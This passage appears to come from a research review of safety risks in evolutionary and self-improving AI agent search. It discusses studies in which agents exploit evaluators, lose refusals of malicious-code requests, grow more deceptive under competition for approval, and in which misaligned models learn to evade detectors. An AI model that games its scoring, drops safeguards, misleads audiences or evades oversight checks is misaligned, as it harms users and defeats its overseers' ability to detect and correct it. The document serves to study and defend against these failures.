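Cheng and colleagues also recommend scoring correctness, efficiency and robustness together, and including tests designed to provoke exploits. They don't report how much this reduces exploits. The effect depends on how the team combines the scores. Suppose a kernel's fitness is its speed-up plus 10 times the share of its outputs that are correct. A correct kernel that is 1.5 times faster scores 11.5, while a kernel that is 50 times faster and always wrong scores 50. If the team instead multiplies the speed-up by the share of correct outputs, the correct kernel scores 1.5 and the wrong one scores zero. Extra signals also help only if they can catch different mistakes, because three tests that read the same corrupted memory will all pass the same wrong answer.

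Another option is to have a person or a model compare two candidates and pick the better one. A score of ten billion then counts as one win, so it cannot dominate an average. But an exploit that wins every comparison will still take over the population. A search that picks parents by rank also already ignores how far ahead a candidate is.

Judges can be exploited too. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe how training on human choices between pairs of answers can reward an authoritative tone or attractive formatting. When a model replaces the human judge, training can exploit the judging model's blind spots instead. Dharna and colleagues mention language models that manipulated a labelling system to appear more successful. Comparisons therefore suit tasks with no reliable numerical measure, such as judging whether an explanation is clear.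 For a packing problem, an exact calculation of the overlaps is safer.

### Criticising the evaluator before the run

AlphaEvolve's interface adds two checks before a long search begins. The user first runs the starting program and the evaluation function in a small test, and looks at the scores and pictures. A separate agent then reviews the set-up for exploits that the AlphaEvolve team has seen before. Both checks take little time compared with a search that may last several days.

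Bäuerle and colleagues report that users found this critique helpful for spotting flaws, but exploits still commonly appeared during the runs. They acknowledge that their evidence for its effectiveness is limited. They had no comparison group without the critique, and participants could also ask the development team for help. A list of known exploits is also least useful for catching new ones.

A randomised comparison would be feasible at this scale. If exploits appeared in 20% of experiments without the critique and 10% with it, about 200 experiments in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The mathematicians often ran many versions of the same problem, and those runs are not independent. The trial should therefore assign whole problems to one group or the other, and it would need more than 200 experiments per group.

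## Changes in safety behaviour that selection did not score

Even a flawless evaluator measures only how well agents do its task. Suppose the engineer evolves coding agents on ordinary programming problems. None of the problems involves writing a virus, so an agent that would refuse to write one scores the same as an agent that would comply. If fewer agents would refuse at the end of the run than at the start, she can't tell from her log.

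### Three ways to lose a trait that nobody scores

A tendency to refuse requests that look malicious may lower an agent's fitness, because the agent may also refuse a legitimate problem about network security, which counts as a failure. If nothing in the selection set triggers a refusal, the tendency doesn't lower fitness in this way, although a separate safety step could still use up time or tokens that the agent needs for the task.

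The population may lose the habit of refusing by chance. If 18 of 20 founders refuse reliably and refusing has no effect on copying, descendants of the other two will take over in 10% of runs. Rewriting prompts causes further losses, which the search does not correct because they do not lower the score. If each rewrite has a 2% chance of deleting a safety instruction from an agent's prompt, only 36% of lineages will still have it after 50 rewrites.

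Refusals may also disappear as a side effect of selection for something else, the reverse of a behaviour spreading by hitchhiking. The agent with the best debugging routine may happen to be one that never refused, or a single change may both raise the score and stop the refusals.

The engineer can tell these apart by repeating the run many times with parents chosen at random, and by restoring the refusals in the final agent.

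| Cause | Losses under selection, compared with random copying | Effect of restoring refusals on the task score |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing costs fitness | More frequent | Score falls |
| Chance | About as frequent | No change |
| Accidental link to a useful trait | About as frequent, but sooner | No change |
| One change raises the score and stops refusals | More frequent | Score falls if she undoes the change, but not if she adds refusals back another way |

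### Self-improving agents that stopped refusing

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) examines whether agents lose safety behaviour as they improve themselves. One experiment selects among variants using AFlow, which searches over workflows, the programs that arrange calls to a language model. The search started from a one-step workflow, ran for 20 iterations on ordinary coding exercises from HumanEval, and kept the best performer. Shao and colleagues then gave the first and last workflows 160 requests for malicious code from the RedCode-Gen benchmark. Refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the share of successful attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

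The winning workflow asks the model for three solutions and then asks it to choose one. Shao and colleagues noticed that the choosing step favoured detailed answers. In one case it chose a program that contacted an attacker's server over one that only printed a message. A refusal is the least detailed answer. If each attempt refused independently with probability 0.363, all three would refuse 4.8% of the time (0.363³), so a step that always preferred code to a refusal could explain nearly the whole drop in refusals. Attempts at the same request usually agree more often than independent attempts would, which would make the drop caused by this preference smaller, so the workflow may have weakened refusals in other ways too.

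HumanEval gives a model little reason to refuse, so a tendency to refuse probably did not lower scores there. A single change, the three-solution design, seems to have both raised the score and removed the refusals. Adding a safety reminder to the choosing step raised refusals only to 13.1%. But the comparison before and after the search covers only one starting workflow and one winner. If the language model behind AFlow often proposes this design, workflows picked at random would also have lost refusals. Testing every workflow from the search, including the discarded ones, would settle this.

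Other experiments changed only an agent's memory. SE-Agent, a coding agent built here on Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked on 50 software problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies that had helped. With those notes in its prompt, it refused 54.4% of the RedCode-Gen requests, down from 99.4%. The drop is far too large to be noise, but the prompt's instructions had changed too. The original was one sentence describing the model as a helpful coding assistant, and the new one also told it to learn from earlier successes in completing the current task. When Shao and colleagues added that the memories were for reference only, refusals rose to 66.9%, so the wording matters. Repeating the test with the same instructions but notes on an unrelated subject would show how much of the drop came from what the agent had learned. No agents compete in this experiment, so it cannot identify a fitness cost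 or drift.

Shao and colleagues also used AgentNet, which gives a model records of past successes and failures. They wrote the records themselves in most of these tests. When shown the records, leading models chose the action that had succeeded in the past, against the interests of the user or the business, in more than 60% of cases. They never did so without the records. The tests show that a misleading memory can cause this behaviour, but they don't measure how often agents build such a memory themselves.

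In another test, an agent built its own memory over 100 rounds with simulated customers. Its rate of unsafe answers held steady and then jumped at round 60, after it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. Declining refunds seems to have lowered this agent's ratings, which is the closest any of these experiments comes to showing that safe behaviour reduces fitness. But the raters were language models following a prompt, and the rating prompt in the paper's appendix, written for a sales setting, awards a high score only if the salesperson lies. A penalty that experimenters build into the score is not evidence that ordinary tasks penalise safe behaviour. Each checkpoint was also tested on only ten queries, and an agent that is unsafe on a fifth of queries has an 11% chance of passing all ten.

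The remaining experiments on safety loss trained a model further. In Absolute-Zero, a model sets itself coding problems and learns from solving them. Shao and colleagues tested two such models on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, every 10 steps for 200 steps and found that safe answers gradually became less common. The finished Absolute-Zero models they tested had also become less safe. SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer, stopped refusing harmful instructions and stopped avoiding phishing sites. Chance is an unlikely explanation because the changes were consistently towards less safety, but the cause may be narrow training of any kind rather than the pursuit of higher scores. Training the same models for as many steps with the rewards shuffled between answers would help to distinguish these two explanations.

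### Competing for an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, asked whether competition for approval makes models less honest. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each of 1,024 products, candidates or news articles, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. El and Zou fine-tuned the model on the version that the majority preferred. A second method, text feedback, also trained it to predict the audience's comments. Both methods further train a model on selected outputs, without a population of competing models.

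GPT-4o then checked messages about another 1,024 items per task. The table gives the percentage of messages with each problem before and after text feedback, followed by the average relative change across both models and both methods. The last column comes from a repeat of the experiment in which El and Zou described the audience using age, income and similar facts instead of biographies.

| Problem | Qwen | Llama | Average change | Second audience |
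|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9 → 1.3 | 2.3 → 2.6 | +29% | +18% |
| Populism in elections | 26.7 → 29.9 | 23.0 → 25.0 | +10% | +19% |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7 → 7.2 | 5.1 → 6.4 | +25% | 0% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6 → 1.9 | 1.0 → 1.4 | +22% | −6% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7 → 4.8 | 7.8 → 5.5 | +71% | +9% |

Populism and misrepresentation rose on average with both audiences, while the other three results depended heavily on the audience or the model. Some of the relative changes are large only because the starting rates are tiny. For example, training Qwen on preferred pitches alone increased misrepresentation by 57%, from about 9 messages in 1,024 to about 15. The published error bars come from running the check three times, so they do not include variation between training runs.

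The abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism. The social media figures come from the same model and training method.

If honesty reduced approval, models that became less honest should have won more often. El and Zou report a strong positive correlation in 8 of 10 cases, but each case has only three versions of a model to compare. Two results go against the pattern. Qwen misrepresented more in sales, but its win rate rose by only 0.08 points, and Llama won more often on social media while spreading less disinformation. In a separate test, people preferred the trained Llama's pitches in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, which confirms that the pitches had become more persuasive but doesn't show that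 dishonesty was the reason.

The training pairs could provide a more direct test by showing how often the audience preferred the misleading pitch when exactly one of the two was misleading. At Llama's starting rate, there would be only about 46 such pairs, enough to detect a strong preference but not a mild one. Two more training runs would also help. One would train on a pitch picked at random from each pair, to measure the effect of fine-tuning without the audience's choices. The other would train only on preferred pitches that were also accurate. If that model won as often as the original, the dishonesty would have been selected along with other traits without helping the model win.

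### Does safety carry a fitness cost?

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security threats, suggests that scoring candidates on task performance alone "may systematically discard safety-preserving variants". It calls this a "safety tax" and cites one source for it. The hypothesis is reasonable, but the experiments above do not establish it. AFlow's workflow could lose its refusals even if keeping them would not lower its task score, and El and Zou's results are mixed.

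Even a small reduction in score would matter over a long run. Suppose a safety instruction lowers an agent's true score by 1 point, and each measured score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 4 points. In a single comparison, the agent loses to an otherwise identical one without the instruction 57% of the time. This is close to chance, but the bias is in the same direction in every generation. The two-by-two design, with the safety instruction as the trait, would test for this effect directly.

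### Using a safety check as a filter

A team could also run a safety check on every candidate and stop those that fail from becoming parents. Suppose 20 of 100 candidates are bad, and the check catches 80% of the bad ones but wrongly rejects 10% of the good ones. Then 4 bad candidates and 72 good ones pass, so 5.3% of the survivors are bad. If a second check has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first's, 0.8 bad candidates and 64.8 good ones pass both on average, so 1.2% of the survivors are bad.

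Running the same check again may not remove any more bad candidates. If the check missed those four because of how they behave, it will miss them again, along with any copies that inherit the behaviour. In that case, if it wrongly rejects good candidates at random, the second pass removes another tenth of them and raises the bad share to 5.8%.

#### Filtering and training against a detector

mattmacdermott (2025), in *validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, argues that filtering with a detector is different in kind from training against it. Suppose only 10% of a team's training ideas produce an aligned model, one that wants what its developers intend. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If the team tries ideas at random and stops at the first model that passes, the probability that this model is aligned is

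(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%.

Now suppose the team penalises a model during training whenever it fails the test, and a tiny change in the weights can turn a fail into a pass. Misaligned models will probably learn to pass while staying misaligned, so the probability that a model is aligned will stay near 10%. In mattmacdermott's analogy, asking strangers to translate a phrase into French is a good way to find a French speaker, but offering a million pounds for the translation mostly finds people who look it up.

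A reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, objects that the trials are not independent, because the same people devise the ideas and face the same underlying difficulty. Suppose there are two equally likely cases, an easier one in which 20% of the ideas work and a harder one in which none do. The average is still 10%, but the first model to pass is aligned 69% of the time in the easier case and never in the harder one. The overall probability is therefore 35%, and a long series of failures should lower it further.

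The reply also points out that training on a test may produce more aligned models even as it weakens the test. If training raised the aligned share from 10% to 60% but made the test useless, the team would still do better than with the filter. Neither post reports an experiment, so it is unknown how often real training would have this effect.

#### Filtering in every generation

The 50% calculation also assumes that each new model is developed independently of earlier test results. mattmacdermott acknowledges that developers usually use validation scores to guide their next idea, but considers the resulting overfitting a much smaller problem than training on the test. Evolution with a filter is an extreme version of such guidance because every new candidate descends from one that passed.

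The table continues the example with 20 bad candidates in 100. After each check, the survivors refill the population. The last two columns assume that copies inherit the ability to evade the check and that wrongful rejections are random. The last column also assumes that bad candidates leave 20% more copies because their behaviour helps them on the task.

| Checks so far | Bad share: independent errors | Bad share: inherited misses | Bad share: inherited misses and a task advantage |
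|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 7.8% | 14.9% |
| 10 | almost 0% | 12.5% | 42.5% |

New variants make this worse. Suppose every candidate starts out good, 5% of the copies of good candidates turn bad in each generation, and the check misses one in five of those. About 1% of the survivors are bad after one generation. After 20 generations, about 60% are bad, because the check never removes the ones it missed and wrongly rejects a tenth of the good ones each time. Without the wrongful rejections, the figure after 20 generations would be about 26%. In both calculations, candidates that the check cannot catch accumulate even though nobody trains against it, much as Ofria's organisms evolved to pass his replication test.

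mattmacdermott's argument therefore holds best for a check that a team runs once, on candidates whose development the check did not influence. In a footnote, mattmacdermott suggests that a few decent, independent detectors together could be as good as one very good one. In an evolutionary search, the team could use one detector in every generation and save a different one for the end. The finalists should come from several separate runs, since those from a single run may all have inherited the same miss. If a finalist fails, the team should start again from an ancestor that predates the problem. Editing the finalist until it passes would turn the last detector into another target. The two detectors also need different weaknesses. Wang and colleagues hypothesise that models and evaluators which adapt to each other settle on shared blind spots, and two detectors built from the same language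 model may share some from the start.

### What to measure during a run

The engineer should test refusals and honesty on items that don't affect which agents get copied. To test refusals, she needs both harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them, because an agent that refuses everything would look safe on harmful requests alone. To test honesty, she could ask agents to report on work whose outcome she can check.

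Testing every generation shows when a change began and which ancestors to compare. Researchers do not have to test every member. With 280 harmful requests, testing the current best agent and one random member in each of 20 generations requires 11,200 answers, compared with 112,000 for testing all 20 members of the population.

The number of items she needs depends on how rare the behaviour is. With about 280 items per version, she has an 80% chance of detecting a fall in refusals from 99% to 95%. She needs about 7,700 per version, several times as many as El and Zou used, for the same chance of detecting a rise in misrepresentation from 1% to 1.5%. Testing both versions on the same items can reduce these numbers.

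She also needs two kinds of null run. In one, she retests the unchanged starting agent, as Xu and colleagues did. In the other, she repeats the search with the same rewriting model, prompts and memory but chooses parents at random. If refusals fall clearly further in the real runs than in either kind of null run, she can restore refusals in the final agents and see whether the task score drops.
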